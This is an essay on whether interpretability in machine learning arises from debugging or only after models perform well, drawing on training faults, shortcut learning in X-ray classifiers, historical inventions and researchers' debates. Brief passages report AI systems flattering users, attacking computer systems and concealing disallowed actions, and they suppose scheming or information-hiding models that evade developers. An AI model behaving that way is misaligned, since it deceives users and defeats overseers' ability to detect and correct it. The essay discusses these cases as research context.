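# Does interpretability in machine learning come from debugging, or only after performance is achieved?

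## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, interpretability means understanding, in terms a person can use, what a trained model has learned and how it computes its outputs. The word also refers to the research that seeks this understanding. Engineers often get a model to work before anyone can explain how it works. Some people in the field think understanding comes after performance, if at all. Others think engineers gain it along the way, because they can't find a system's faults or make it much larger without learning something about how it works. Both sides can cite real cases, partly because they use "interpretability", "debugging" and "performance" to mean different things.

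### How a network learns

The dispute is mostly about neural networks. One example is a network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Its input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, the number it outputs for that input. Units in the next layer do the same with the activations of the layer before, and the last layer outputs the probability. Almost everything the network has learned is stored in its weights.

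The weights usually start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Each training X-ray comes with the right answer, and the training program works out a loss, a single number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer: the loss is 0.51 when p is 0.6, and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The program then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. From these values, the gradient, it gets the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error, and it takes a small step that way:

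w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The program repeats this over many batches of X-rays until the loss stops falling.

Engineers can train a model without knowing what any weight is for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn a task from data instead of following hand-written instructions as ordinary software does, and that the optimisation process determines the features in every layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but need not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built" (Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*). Zech, Badgeley and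 colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an X-ray network with 6,963,081 parameters. They had access to every parameter, but reading the values would not have told them which image features the network relied on.

Performance is how well a model does the task its makers test it on, such as its accuracy on X-rays held back from training. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that computing such a score requires only the model's predictions and the right answers. A team can therefore improve performance for years without being able to explain how the model works. The score can also overstate how well the model will work in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky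 a system will be in the world.

### Five kinds of fault

Debugging means finding and removing the cause of a fault in a model's code, training, data or behaviour. How much this teaches an engineer about the model depends heavily on the fault.

Some faults are code errors. Many of these crash the program, but others are silent. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent error in software that spreads training over many processors, where a faulty mask made the program fetch the wrong entries for some words. After 4,000 training steps, which took more than six hours, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 3%. The paper's tool catches such errors by comparing intermediate values with those of a trusted version that runs on a single processor. It found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in a widely used training library. This kind of debugging teaches the engineer about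 the code but nothing about what the network has learned.

Optimisation can fail even when the code works as intended. In large language models, the loss sometimes spikes mid-training. Teams long dealt with these spikes by going back to a saved copy of the model, skipping the data near the spike or changing the learning rate. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) object that this treats symptoms. They studied runs that train normally for most of their length and then deteriorate permanently. Earlier work had shown that the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) lets the scores for all the words in the vocabulary drift together. In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, since only the differences between scores affect the prediction. But computers round numbers, and rounding erases more of those differences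 as the scores get larger. When Chen and colleagues computed the last layer in higher precision, training stayed stable over the lengths they tried.

Another source of faults is bad data, such as wrong labels, too few examples, or one class that far outnumbers the rest. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) catalogued faults from 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum threads and from 20 interviews, then asked 21 other developers which ones they had met. Faults in the training data were the most common, met by 95% of the developers, and 78% of those who had met them rated the effort of finding and fixing them as high. Nobody gave that rating to arrays of the wrong shape, a typical coding mistake. This is a large difference, though the sample was small.

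A network can also score well on correctly labelled data by relying on the wrong cue, one that merely happens to accompany the right answer. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, a study of COVID-19 classifiers, recounts how some earlier models had learned to recognise children, or patients lying down, instead of the disease. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. They were at lower risk in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A test set from the same source cannot expose this kind of fault, since the cue works there too. The fault overlaps with bad data, since better data may remove the cue, but somebody usually has to suspect it first.

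Unwanted behaviour is conduct that the makers of a capable model did not intend and do not want. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users extravagantly and urge impulsive actions. According to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and users' reports revealed it. Anthropic's models have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives such incidents as one reason the company's interpretability researchers now spend much of their time on root causes.

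The claim that debugging produces interpretability will seem obvious to a reader who thinks of the asthma case and doubtful to one who thinks of a code error.

### Three things people call interpretability

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's outputs but may not reveal how it produces them. He also counted understanding the training algorithm as transparency. These distinctions matter when asking whether interpretability comes from debugging or only after performance is achieved.

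Understanding training dynamics means knowing why training converges, stalls or diverges. Chen and colleagues' account of rounding error is an example. It would hold whether a model was trained on poetry or tax law, so it explains the training process but reveals little about what a particular network has learned. Under a strict definition, this kind of understanding is related to interpretability but is not part of it.

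A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces for a model's output after the model has been trained. The standard example is a heat map laid over an X-ray to show which regions raised the model's predicted probability of pneumonia.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network from its weights and activations. Amodei gives the example of a language model naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found internal features for "Dallas" that activated a feature for "Texas", which together with "capital" activated "Austin". People have recently begun to use the term more loosely. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls pragmatic interpretability, meaning work on problems that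 bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

The answer depends largely on which of these count as interpretability. If training dynamics count, it is easy to argue that interpretability comes from debugging, because a team whose training run has collapsed has a strong reason to find out why. If only post hoc explanations count, interpretability comes after performance almost by definition, because the method needs a trained model to explain, though that model may be an early version that performs badly. For mechanistic interpretability, neither the definition nor an obvious incentive settles the order, so one has to look at what happened.

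### Four views of the order of events

On the performance-first view, builders make systems work and only later, if ever, make them understandable. If that is right, there should be long gaps between a method's success and its explanation, and explanations should seldom alter the next model. This view draws on an older idea that many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised that idea as a "common view". If it is true, builders who choose methods by performance would keep choosing opaque ones.

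The debugging view is that understanding develops alongside performance because builders need it to find and fix faults. If this view is right, studies should begin with a fault, the gap between performance and understanding should be short, and later models should differ because of what the studies found.

According to the legibility view, networks become easier to interpret as they get better, even if nobody aims for this. If so, measurements should show that strong networks are more legible than weak ones, even where nobody debugged anything. Amodei remarks that models "are not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". This is compatible with the view, which doesn't require anyone to optimize for legibility, but it means that the view's defenders need measurements.

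The deliberate-effort view is that neither debugging nor performance yields enough understanding, so understanding needs its own research. If so, it should grow with the people and money put into it and fall behind where nobody funds it. Amodei's description of a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" fits this view.

These views overlap. Someone can accept the performance-first account of the past and the deliberate-effort account of what to do about it, and the debugging view may hold for failed optimisation while failing for unwanted behaviour. Historical cases help only if one asks the same things of each:

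1. What prompted the study: a fault, or something else, such as curiosity or a regulator's demand?
2. Which came first, the performance or the understanding, and by how long?
3. Did the understanding change the next model?
4. Did it go beyond the one fault?

A fault at the start is weak support for the debugging view if the answers to the last two questions are no, because engineers may have patched the system without learning much from it.

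### A hospital model that fails elsewhere

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Hospital A tests a pneumonia network on 1,000 X-rays. Half come from a portable machine, which staff wheel to patients too ill to stand and which prints a small mark in the corner of the film. Of these 500 patients, 450 have pneumonia. The other half come from a fixed machine that prints no mark, and 30 of those patients have pneumonia. Suppose the network has learned only that the mark means pneumonia. It classifies 450 marked films and 470 unmarked ones correctly, an accuracy of 92%.

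Hospital B has the same two machines but uses the portable one as readily for broken legs as for chest problems. Pneumonia appears in 200 of its 500 marked films and 150 of its 500 unmarked films. The rule is right on 200 marked films and 350 unmarked ones, so its accuracy drops to 55%.

The engineers could retrain the network with several thousand more films from hospital B, raising accuracy there to, say, 85%. The network may now use the lungs, or it may have learned to tell the two hospitals apart and apply a different shortcut in each. Accuracy would be the same either way, so retraining alone doesn't give the engineers any understanding of the network, and the fix may fail at a third hospital.

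Zech and colleagues encountered a similar problem. They pooled X-rays from two hospital systems and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new films from the same two systems and 0.815 on films from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from one system and 1.2% from the other, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital did so for more than 99.9% of the films from those two systems. The researchers then drew samples that differed only in how far apart the two systems' pneumonia rates were. With one of the largest differences, the network scored 0.899 on films from the two systems and 0.641 on films from the third. With equal rates, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. Changing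 the data closed the gap once the researchers had an idea of what the network was relying on.

In the invented case, the engineers could tabulate the 450 errors at hospital B by age, sex, ward and machine. The machine column would show 300 false alarms on marked films and 150 misses on unmarked films. The engineers would then know how the model behaves but could only hypothesize about why, because the mark, the patient's lying posture and the grain of the portable machine's images would all produce the same table. They would also find this pattern only if someone had recorded the machine. At one of Zech and colleagues' hospitals, the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

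They could instead inspect which inputs the network relies on. When they paint over the mark and run the films again, every "pneumonia" changes to "no pneumonia". They then paste the mark onto films of healthy patients, and the network predicts pneumonia. This rules out posture and grain. They now understand one cue in the post hoc sense, since they can state what the network uses and predict how it will perform at hospital C. Explaining how the weights turn the mark into an answer would take mechanistic work.

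Real networks are rarely so easy to correct. In Zech and colleagues' sample of X-rays from one hospital system, on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so painting over one corner would have achieved little. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, reports that networks still used cues specific to the data source after the researchers had removed large age differences and image-processing artefacts and cropped the images to the lungs.

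The invented case shows how the four questions apply. A fault prompted the study. If the engineers crop the corners before training again, the understanding changes the next model. If they go on to test every later network for marks and machine types, it goes beyond the one fault. Which came first depends on how performance is measured. Measured by the 92% at hospital A, performance came before understanding, by however long the model took to reach hospital B. But if performance means working in a hospital the model has not seen, the model had not achieved it yet, and understanding came first. Lipton argued that people demand interpretability exactly when test scores don't match real-world consequences, so many of the real cases are likely to have this ambiguity too.

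## Arguments for each order, and the replies

Most arguments about which comes first rest on an assumption about who has a reason to understand a model, and when they come to have it. The best-known clash took place in December 2017 at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS), where Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won the "test of time" award for an older paper. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to compare machine learning to alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he complained that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

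### Alchemy and the steam engine

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good, but wrote that inventing new methods is another important goal and that, in the history of technology, the invention has almost always come before the theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science.

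He attributes this pattern to incentives. Left to themselves, theorists study simple phenomena, and they won't take on a complicated one until a working machine makes it matter in practice. If he is right, a field that waits for theory before it builds anything will wait a long time, because nobody will be working on the theory.

LeCun thought the field had already made this mistake once. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would converge on a good solution, although in practice it usually did. He said researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with better guarantees. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing they are somewhere else. Among the methods they adopted instead, he listed random features, the subject of Rahimi and Recht's winning paper.

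In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that "alchemical" approaches speed people up and fix immediate problems, and that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He called the problem one of pedagogy, because researchers talk about entire models instead of small building blocks, and a newcomer sees something like magic. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let the best builders pass on what they knew.

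Rahimi supposed that LeCun was so good at building deep models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. If he was right, the builders had been learning all along, but what they learned reached other people in a usable form late or never. A historian who dates understanding by its first published explanation would then date it too late. But having a feel for which design will train well is still far from knowing what a trained network has learned.

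Readers of the *Windows on Theory* post raised two objections to LeCun. One was that no theorist holds the view he was attacking, that people should be forbidden to use anything they don't fully understand. The other applied the street light comparison to benchmarks, arguing that researchers who only push up scores may miss that tiny changes to an input can make a network fail dramatically. The post itself mostly sided with LeCun on practical work, but it defended looking under the street light when the goal is to understand the terrain, because one can sensibly begin with the simplest case and work outward.

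LeCun and Rahimi were arguing about why methods work. In a 2019 comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), Steven Byrnes distinguished understanding why an architecture and training setup suits a task from understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model. He expected the field to make progress on understanding architectures "by default", because researchers who know why a design works will outcompete those who search blindly. He did not expect the same for particular trained models unless people worked hard to make it a priority. If he is right, we can't use LeCun's history to predict when interpretability will arrive, even if that history is correct in every detail.

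### What Watt learned from a faulty engine

LeCun wrote that criticizing the field for its lack of theory was like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz. He is right that steam engines came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. But the people who built engines in between may still have learned something about how the engines worked.

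Watt is an awkward example for LeCun. In 1763, when Watt was an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, the university gave him a small model of a Newcomen engine to repair. It ran out of steam after a few strokes. Watt measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times what the cylinder could hold. The engine condensed its steam by spraying cold water into the cylinder, which also chilled the metal, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the cylinder. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and engines built this way burned far less coal.

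A fault prompted this study, and the result changed the next machine. The result was also somewhat more general than the one fault, since the advice to keep the cylinder hot applies to any engine of that type. But the Newcomen engine had been in use for half a century by then. Many of these engines stood at coal mines, where fuel was cheap and the owners had little reason to ask where the heat went. The engines had wasted heat from the start, but the waste became worth tracing only when somebody cared about it.

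The airplane fits LeCun's pattern even less well. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. They built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings in it, and used the measurements to design a better glider, all before their first powered flight in 1903. Most of the mathematical theory of wings that engineers later relied on came after that flight.

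LeCun's generalization holds for general theory in both cases, but builders also came to understand a particular fault through measurement before the theory arrived. Two famous inventions can't show how common this is, but they do show that the debugging view is compatible with a machine coming before its theory.

Steam engines may also be a limited guide to neural networks. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Watt could take the model engine apart, and he knew what each part was for because somebody had designed it for that job. Nobody designs the units of a neural network for particular jobs, so an engineer can measure the network's errors as carefully as Watt measured steam and still not know which part to examine. This difference weakens LeCun's analogy, since theory may not catch up as it did before, but it equally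 weakens any hope that tracing faults will teach engineers as much as it taught Watt.

Two kinds of evidence could count against LeCun's argument. Someone might have understood a network first, and that understanding might have made better performance possible. Or practical importance might fail to attract enough people who can explain how the networks work. Neural networks have been commercially important for more than a decade, so the longer explanations lag, the weaker that attraction must be.

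### Who asks for understanding

LeCun went further in a debate at the same conference on whether machine learning needs interpretability. He argued that interpretability isn't crucial for AI to benefit society, at least in the vast majority of uses. If he is right, a company gives up little by releasing a working model that it can't explain, and customers won't punish it.

One can accept this about customers and still disagree about builders. An engineer who has to make a phone's camera recognize faces in bad light might need to know how it recognizes them, even though the phone's owner doesn't. On this reply, the test of an interpretability method is whether its findings help somebody design a better algorithm, even if that takes years.

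In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 KDnuggets article, Lipton wrote that in his experience demands for interpretability came from outside the core machine learning community, from stakeholders who encountered these systems once they were in use. He added that these people usually want to know what is happening in the model, while the theory researchers can offer is more often about the learning algorithm. If the people who want explanations are not the people who build the models, understanding will tend to come after performance because those who want it arrive later. This was his impression rather than a survey finding. It would count against him if builders regularly examined their models' internals when no customer, doctor or regulator had asked them to.

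The oldest performance-first argument is the "common view" in MIRI's 2013 essay that more accurate methods tend to be less transparent. This bears on the order of events only if the market rewards builders for accuracy. To support the view, the essay quotes a 2009 work by Nusser that classes neural networks and support vector machines as accurate but opaque, and rules, decision trees and linear models as readable but weaker. It also cites a graph on which two other researchers placed four methods by transparency and by how widely useful they were. The most useful methods tended to be the least transparent. The essay acknowledges that four methods are a tiny sample but maintains that the trend holds more broadly.

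The essay complicates its own summary by noting that transparency may change with scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to follow than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it is much less clear which is easier with 100,000 of each. Lipton's article made a similar point about linear models. We would expect a linear model that predicts diabetes from thousands of measurements to put a large positive weight on sugar intake. But if blood glucose is also an input and predicts better, the model shifts weight to it, and the weight on sugar intake may shrink or even turn negative. Reading that weight as a finding about sugar would then be misleading. Decision trees have a similar problem with scale, because matching the accuracy of other methods typically takes hundreds or thousands of trees combined.

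The trade-off therefore looks large when people compare a small simple model with a large neural network, and smaller when they compare models of similar accuracy. The clearest evidence against it would be a method that is easy to follow and performs as well as the opaque ones on the same hard task. Weaker evidence would be tools that make an existing opaque model readable without reducing its accuracy. The 2013 essay left room for this when it asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

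Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" provides a reason not to try to understand models even where understanding is possible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) summarizes the lesson as the claim that scaling up simple systems always wins over building customized systems that rely on human knowledge. A builder who believes this has little reason to study a model's weaknesses, because a larger model would soon make any repair obsolete and the money would be better spent on computing power.

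Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, argues that insights from interpretability need not take the form of clever custom repairs. His example is how transformers, the networks behind current language models, track word order. Early versions used absolute positions, numbering each place in the text. Researchers studied how this worked and where it failed, and they found other schemes that handled much longer texts. Potts thinks scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. If he is right, understanding removed an obstacle to scaling, and the Bitter Lesson gives no reason to expect the gain to disappear. It is less clear whether the researchers understood a trained model or just noticed a limit in a design. Potts himself says that interpretability guided the work "in a broad sense".

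The Bitter Lesson is easy to test in principle. One would find improvements that came from studying a model's internals and check whether they are still in use after several generations of models and a large increase in computing power.

### Interpretability tools as debuggers

In 2023, some people feared that understanding models might make them more capable. *Request* (So8res, 2023) asked readers to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities and suggested that they try to figure out how modern systems work instead. A commenter replied that the two kinds of research are not so easily separated, because successful interpretability tools will be debugging and analysis tools of a type known to be very useful for making systems more capable. Graphics programmers have detailed tools for seeing what their software is doing, and the commenter thought it "absolutely insane" that people so often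 build complex deep learning systems without such tools.

In its most commercial form, the debugging view is that competing developers will want interpretability tools because those who can see inside their models will improve them faster. A long run of progress by people who had no such tools and didn't feel they needed them would count against this argument.

Dan H, a safety researcher, thought the field had already had such a run. In *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, Dan H asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. According to Dan H, transparency research had so far added "pretty much zero" to capabilities, though it was conceivable that the two were entangled. Dan H also proposed settling such disputes by measuring how much each new technique changes general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and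 separately how much it changes safety, such as how well people can detect a hidden malicious behavior.

That would work well for a finished technique. It would miss a researcher who reads about a mechanism inside one model and uses the idea to design the next, because the interpretability work would then appear only as a citation. The only example anyone offered Dan H in the thread was of this sort. It was Hyena, an architecture designed for much longer texts, whose paper cites several pieces of interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. The commenter who offered the example hedged about whether Hyena would do what its paper claimed. A citation also falls well short of decisive influence, so this was a weak answer by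 Dan H's terms.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had given a different kind of answer four years earlier, in the comments on evhub's post. Shah argued that people build useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately. In AI, putting things together at random only seems to work surprisingly well, Shah said, because outsiders never see the random attempts that failed. This is a fair warning about the published record, which contains few failures. But it also makes the debugging view harder to check, since the evidence for it would be in work that nobody wrote up.

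By 2025 Potts could list more advances, including a leading image classifier from 2013, newer language-model architectures that drew on induction heads, and an improvement to transformers that process images. The claim that interpretability improves models was a warning in the 2023 thread, but Potts made it as a recommendation, because he was writing for a meeting of interpretability researchers and wanted the field to "book some more concrete wins". People on both sides had a reason to hope for one answer, so the individual cases deserve more weight than anyone's summary of them.

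Potts also made a much broader claim, that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He conceded that this analysis is often free-form and mixed with intuition, but still counted it as interpretability. A definition that wide makes the debugging view almost impossible to refute. Nobody improves a model without looking at how it behaves, so every improvement would count as a success for interpretability.

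Potts doesn't keep to that definition when he turns to safety. He discusses ChatGPT's flattery of its users. Developers found the causes by free-form analysis and fixed the problem by changing later training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced a mechanism inside the network. Potts concludes that he still lacks a success story for interpretability in safety, even though he had earlier counted free-form analysis as interpretability. The flattery case is a success for the debugging view under the wide definition and a failure under the narrow one, which would also exclude several of the innovations that he credits to the study of networks.

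In December 2025, advocates of ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand networks completely, drew their own comparison with debugging. They argued that testing a model from outside is like adding print statements to a faulty program, while a full mechanistic account would be like having a debugger. Each print statement displays some value while the program runs, which reveals only a little, and the results together may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything in it, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. On this argument, the difference should matter most when two explanations predict the same behavior, for example when an honest model and a scheming one would give the same answers.

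A critic replied that someone designing a debugger for neural networks would come up with something quite different. A capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any human can keep in mind. A programmer using a debugger doesn't try to understand the whole program either, but looks for one fault in the parts that might be responsible and stops when it is fixed. The advocates could answer that people only need to be able to look up any particular detail when they want it. The critic said they would then have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. This is hard in practice. When researchers disable one component, for instance, others sometimes take over its function.

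This objection matters for the order of events because it limits what we can expect debugging to produce. Someone fixing a fault has a reason to understand only the part of the model that causes it. If the debugging view is right, we should therefore find many local explanations and few complete ones. Experiments can also test the comparison with a debugger. If it holds, people with access to a model's internals should find faults that people without it miss, or find the same faults sooner. If they don't, developers have no reason to prefer debugging with that access.

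### Whether better networks become easier to read

The performance-first view and the debugging view both assume that somebody has to work to understand the model. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah suggested that some of that understanding might come on its own. He gave several reasons to expect that advanced AI would be safe without extra effort by people focused on the long-term future. One was that researchers will fix problems as they appear. Another was that stronger systems will be easier to interpret because they will use features that humans also use. These two reasons are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other, since the first is about people and the second is about networks.

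The claim about networks is that a network trained on a narrow set of examples can use many features that humans ignore, such as a mark in the corner of an X-ray, because those features happen to work within that set. As the range of examples widens, such features stop helping, and the ones that remain useful are more likely to be those that people rely on to get around in the world. Shah mentioned objects, three-dimensional space, causes, wanting and deceiving. The incentive comes from training, because a network that has to predict many different things lowers its error by learning general features, whether or not any engineer wants to interpret them.

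One interviewer asked Shah why a powerful system would stop at human features and not go on to better ones. Shah thought it would eventually go past them but would probably learn them first. He said he would be surprised if a system went so far beyond us that it no longer used ideas like deception, or at least if that happened quickly. He called this an intuition that he hoped to be able to argue for later.

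evhub's post set out a related view held by Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah expected networks to go through a stretch of using crisp abstractions that people recognize, then become harder to interpret as their abstractions grow more alien. In the comments he said this decline would be gradual. The abstractions would still be extremely useful to anyone who understood them, but understanding them would take more and more effort. He thought this already happened on a small scale, since studying image classifiers had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart.

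Another interviewer, Sara Haxhia, asked Shah how human-like features would make a neural network any more interpretable. Shah agreed that the raw activations would make no more sense than the electrical signals in his brain. He had in mind techniques like one that Olah used, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting image gives some idea of what the neuron detects. Shah expected such techniques to get easier to use, so that researchers might one day find a neuron that responds to one person deceiving another. In the classifiers of 2019, he said, researchers tended to find things like a detector for "lemon tennis balls".

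Daniel Filan, who reviewed evhub's post about a year after it appeared, thought that worries like Haxhia's were fundamental. A system may use concepts that humans would understand but store them in a form that humans can't find. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan also noted that the image technique produces bizarre, unrecognizable pictures if the program is allowed to search widely enough, which suggests that researchers don't really know what those neurons represent. He added that Go players had had very strong open-source programs for a couple of years and had learned a lot from the programs' moves, but as far as he knew nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside them. He wasn't sure whether that was for lack of trying.

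Filan's objection affects what would count as evidence. If stronger networks are no easier to read than weaker ones, given the same tools and effort, that would count against the legibility view as a prediction about interpretability, though Shah could still be right about the features. If networks do become easier to read over the years, that would support the view only if better tools don't fully explain the change.

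### Whether developers fix causes or patch symptoms

The case for deliberate effort is strongest when it comes from people who wanted the debugging view to be true, and Olah had good reason to want that. In the same comments, he explained why knowing a model's internals ought to help its developers. Researchers get only one or two bits of feedback from most machine learning experiments, namely whether the loss went up or down compared with a baseline. They could learn far more by understanding the resulting model. For example, his team had found that the neurons that detect three-dimensional curves in the image classifier InceptionV1 all form together in one place. Anyone trying to improve the model's handling of curved surfaces might add neurons there.

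In practice, Olah said, while his team was thinking about where extra neurons might help, somebody else added many new layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. He called the prevailing trial-and-error approach and automated searches through possible network designs "formidable competitors" to design based on understanding. His best candidate for an improvement that had come from interpretability was a paper on checkerboard patterns in generated images. He found it striking that this success had less to do with raising a standard benchmark score than with getting models to do what people intended.

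Olah had also asked several respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them said they wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. So the demand that the debugging view predicts did exist, but interpretability couldn't yet meet it, and an easier method could. If developers take the easiest route to a better score, they will leave interpretability alone until it becomes competitive, and someone else will have to support the work until then. Olah's comments date from 2019, and several of the advances on Potts's list are more recent, which may show that the gap has narrowed.

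Who did the work in the meantime also matters. Olah wrote that he was probably driven more by aesthetics than by optimism. His first three years or so of trying to understand the insides of networks involved many false starts, and he needed about two more to work out how to use one exciting early result as a scientific tool. A developer who needs a fault fixed before the next release can't wait five years. Potts saw a related problem in the view that pushing ahead and leaving theory for later takes fewer resources for now. He wrote that if he held that view, he would hope someone else held the opposite one. Everyone benefits from understanding once it exists, so each developer has a reason to leave the work to others.

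Developers may also fail to ask for understanding partly because they have always worked without it. Evhub's post reports an analogy of Olah's, in which people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they have seen someone analyze a bridge's structure properly, they notice when the analysis is missing. A period of deliberate effort could similarly create a demand for understanding that lasts after the effort ends. In that case the deliberate-effort view would be true at first and the debugging view later.

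This would matter less if faults forced developers to look for causes anyway, as Shah expected. This claim about people was separate from his claim about networks. He argued that AI systems would improve gradually and fail in smaller ways before they failed catastrophically. Researchers would learn from the small failures, and they had every reason to be careful because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He acknowledged that others expected developers to fix the surface problem, release the system again and hope for the best. He guessed that they were thinking of automated design search, where people use a lot of computing power to search for whatever seems to work. As a counterexample, he cited the large amount of research that followed once somebody had noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly.

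The example shows that a fault can prompt research, but not that the research was applied to the faulty systems. Shah acknowledged that companies had kept their systems in use in the meantime, and he thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. He may well be right, but it also means the companies were under no pressure to understand the cause before they carried on. A fault generally hurts a developer only while users can see it. Retraining on more data, adding a filter or rewriting the model's instructions may hide it within days, and after that a search for the cause costs money and brings in no revenue. The engineers in the invented hospital case could have raised the network's accuracy in this way without learning what it had relied on. The risk of extinction is a powerful reason to be careful, but it has little bearing on a fault that looks minor.

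Asya Bergal, another of the interviewers, raised the harder possibility that developers might not recognize a failure for what it is. A system that hides information might look like one that has merely met an unfamiliar input. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody investigated, but said he had no particular argument to rule it out. The debugging view is weakest here, because developers don't look for the cause of a fault they haven't noticed.

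Two kinds of evidence would help decide between Shah and the people he disagreed with. If developers often kept investigating after the visible problem had gone away, and then built the next system differently, the worry about patches would look exaggerated. If understanding also grew where nobody had funded it as a separate project, the deliberate-effort view would be much weaker. Shah said that historical case studies could change his mind about how the field handles problems by default.

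## Cases in which a diagnosis led to better performance, 1976–2016

The cases that best support the debugging view are those in which researchers traced a fault to its cause and then built something that worked better. Five such cases range from a medical program with hand-written rules to neural networks that generate images. What the researchers understood varied widely, and in only one case did that understanding come from examining what a trained neural network had learned.

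### A missing rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It used rules that people wrote, rather than learning from data. Each rule gave some conditions, a conclusion and a number for the strength of the evidence. To test a possible conclusion, the program looked for rules that could support it and checked their conditions, which often meant consulting further rules.

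MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid, as its developers recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed, in LISP code, the rule the program was currently using. At their weekly meetings, the team saw that showing the rule in English would partly explain to a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then extended the command so that a user could keep typing "why" to follow the reasoning up to the program's main goal.

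Davis also built TEIRESIAS, the subject of his 1976 thesis. It let a medical expert repair MYCIN's rules without knowing how to program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's blood infection came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing.

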